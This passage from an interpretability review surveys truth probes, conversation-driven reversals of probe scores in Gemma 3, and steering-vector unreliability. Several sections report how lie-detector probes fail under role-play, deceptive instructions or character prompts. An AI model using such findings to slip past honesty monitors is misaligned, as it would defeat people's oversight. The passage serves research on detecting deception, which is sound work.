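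The results on joint training conflict less than they seem to, because Azizian and colleagues tested on a task they had left out of training, while Ying and colleagues trained on every domain. When Azizian and colleagues also trained on all seven tasks, the probe performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. It did about as well as the sum of the separately trained probes, which is what nearly orthogonal directions would produce. Joint training can succeed without a shared direction, since a decoder trained on both contexts can read even a perfectly orthogonal code, as the toy case with two units showed. The transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because each probe succeeded on types it had not been trained on.

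The labels in the expectation-inverted set further complicate the conclusion because they mark true statements as lies. A probe of literal truth should therefore score near 0 on this set, and a probe of what the user expects should score near 1. The joint probe's direction may be general, but it cannot represent literal truth, because the probe had to give true statements a high score in ordinary text and a low score under the dishonest prompt.

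A small cosine between two probes is also weaker evidence of separate features than it appears. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are perpendicular, but they give almost the same scores because the activations hardly vary along the second axis. Weighting each axis by its variance raises the cosine from 0 to 0.98. Ying and colleagues found that this weighted measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variation in transfer between their domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The problem with small cosines does not explain away the transfer failures found by Azizian and colleagues, who measured transfer directly.

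Post-training can move truth directions apart. In the original Llama-3.3-70B study, probes from four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model but 0.62 in the version trained for conversation.

### Gemma on opposite day

Context can also change within a single text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a truth probe throughout conversations with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer and half with "no". Each question appeared twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "No", and they recorded the activations as the model processed that word. This let them compare right and wrong answers regardless of which one the model would have given.

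A logistic regression learned to separate right from wrong answers on 90% of the general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If φ is the probe's score, the margin over a set of questions is

Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)].

Suppose the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2. The margin, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, is 5. If the two scores swap, the margin becomes −5. If a conversation instead lowers both scores by 4, both answers now score as false, but the margin stays at 5. A negative margin therefore means that the wrong answer now scores higher than the right one, which an equal drop in both scores cannot cause.

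In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. The probe, trained without any such prompt, separated right answers from wrong ones on new questions before the announcement. The margin between them shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results recurred in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

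In the probe's training data, the right answer was always the answer the model was expected to give, so the probe could have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the correct one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelled them by the facts. The expected answer no longer reliably matched the correct one, so the new probe had to use a feature that stays the same when the instruction reverses the answers. They used this probe for the conversations described below.

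Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to assess statements incorrectly, which reduced its accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict its answer from the middle layers. Long and colleagues suggest that the model continues to represent the facts and reverses its answer later. But when the ordered answer is the opposite of the truth, a direction that predicts one can predict the other with its sign reversed, so this result cannot show whether the activations represent the truth or the answer.

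### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, already published, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they measured the margin for general questions and for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

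The general facts kept roughly their original margin. The margin on topical questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers, which the researchers measured separately, changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
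| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation is useful partly because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute. In the chakra conversation, the model went from mostly right to entirely wrong. The reversal appeared as soon as truth could be read from the network, about a third of the way through its layers, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it does not depend on giving the model someone else's words.

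The scores can also change quickly in other conversations. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin moved back and forth as Gemma processed each side's turns. Lampinen and colleagues also added a turn to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The topical margin then recovered substantially but did not become positive.

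Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it when included in Gemma's context. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may be worse at processing long contexts, so the comparison does not establish that greater size itself makes the scores less stable.

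The researchers also tested steering with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the preceding conversation, so testing only that conversation would not have revealed the reversal in the chakra one.

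### Truth, role or expected answer

In the reversal, particular statements changed position along a direction that still worked for others. General facts kept stable scores. If the whole direction had changed sign, "sound can travel through a vacuum" would have moved to the true side too.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role and represents statements according to how well they fit that role. The argument between two speakers supports this, because a change in the model's knowledge would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. On this view, the direction may keep one meaning, such as "what the current speaker would claim". When the speaker is an ordinary assistant, what it would claim matches what is true, so a probe trained on ordinary answers cannot distinguish the two.

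The opposite-day examples separate truth from a blanket instruction to invert answers, but they do not remove this ambiguity because none of them has a speaker who is right about physics and wrong about chakras. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later collected 8,916 responses from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so the prompt did not indicate which was true.

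Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed. To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three further sets in which truth conflicted with another property:

- In one, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely as the next text.
- In another, the model played someone who privately held a false belief, without an instruction to express it.
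- In the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction, such as to use square brackets.

Every existing probe failed on at least one set. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, worked on all three sets and separated true from false best under the character prompts. At least in these cases, the models still contained information about the assistant's normal answer while playing a character, and the older probes missed it because of their training data. But the characters came from short prompts, so this does not show that the new probe would work in the chakra conversation.

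Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller effects of role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements the figure would have rejected. A prompt was enough to make the model adopt the identity every time. The truth probe scored the figure's beliefs higher than the other false statements, but still on the false side. Even training the model on in-character answers raised the beliefs' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1.

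Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, whereas the Gemma study placed them in the model's. Moving them to the model's turn did not significantly change the results, so placement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that a prompt naming a historical figure makes the pretence explicit, as the stories did, while the conversations gradually committed the model to a position. Nobody has tested this by using the same probe on one set of claims in all three settings.

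Some changes may not require a role. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that adding a premise shifts a related statement along a truth direction. This shift is appropriate when the premise bears on the statement, but irrelevant premises also had a sizeable effect. Moving the premise along the direction moved the related statement as well, which is causal evidence that the model uses one statement's position to place another.

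The Gemma results don't show whether the probed activity affects behaviour, because Lampinen and colleagues measured it after the answer and their steering experiment used a different direction at a different token. They also tested few conversations and few concepts, could not rule out that asking a question changed the model's role, and did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. They still conclude that giving a direction a fixed interpretation can mislead, including when researchers interpret a sparse autoencoder's latents, which they usually assume have one meaning throughout a text.

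### Familiar words on a new map

A conversation can change which statements a model treats as true, and a long enough sequence can change how the model relates ordinary words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over graphs of familiar words, the kind of task on which Lubana and colleagues tested their predictable codes. The graphs were a square grid, a ring and a hexagonal grid, but the input for the ring was random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

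One measure of the result is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose four words form the ring apple, car, bird, sand, and their activations lie at the corners of a square, each 1 unit from the centre. If the order around the square matches the ring, every pair of neighbours has a squared distance of 2 and the energy is 8. If car and bird swap places on the square, two pairs of neighbours lie at opposite corners and the energy rises to 12. The energy would also fall if all the words moved to the same point, so researchers pair it with a second measure, the correlation between distances on the graph and distances in the activations.

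*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment on a grid of 25 words. The activations resembled the grid only after enough context. As the sequence grew, the energy generally fell and the distance correlation rose. But in some combinations of model and graph, the map appeared early and then deteriorated as the context grew.

The same study found that models often could not use the new map flexibly. This is consistent with the results of Lubana and colleagues, who had limited success redirecting a model's predictions on such a graph.

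### How often steering goes the wrong way

Steering directly tests a direction's effects. A common steering vector is the average difference between paired activations with and without some behaviour. Such a vector often strengthens the behaviour on average but not for every input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built vectors from several types of prompt, using 250 training samples and 500 test samples for each type and data set. Every type increased the average preference for the intended answer, but for between 29% and 43% of all samples the preference moved in the opposite direction.

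*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of samples that steering moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets. In the six data sets where steering worked best, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 on the logit scale, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23. Even there, 9.5% to 22.5% of the samples moved the wrong way. In the six worst data sets, about half did, and the average effect was sometimes negative. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half the samples the wrong way, so a share of one half does not show that context reverses the feature.

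The 2025 study found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. If the differences all have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine is c, the average of many differences has length √c. This is also how far a typical difference extends along the steering direction. It is 0.8 when c is 0.64, but only 0.2 when c is 0.04. In the second case, the steering vector captures little of what distinguishes the behaviour in any particular prompt.

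More general truth directions do not necessarily steer a model better. Ying and colleagues added general and specific directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions increased the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced them by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction had also been fitted to sycophancy, which the factual questions did not involve. The results still show that a direction can detect truth across many domains without improving the output when it is added to the activations.

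A feature may also need more than one direction to describe it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how models keep track of what holds in a hypothetical case, a story, someone's beliefs or another time. Relative to a random control, a steering direction had an effect of 0.39 on the type of context it was built for, but only 0.07 on a different type. These margins depended on which random direction served as the control. An eight-dimensional subspace trained to control one type also controlled the others. In three model families, a subspace trained on the past tense switched the future case at rates of 0.81 to 0.90, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for random subspaces of the same size.
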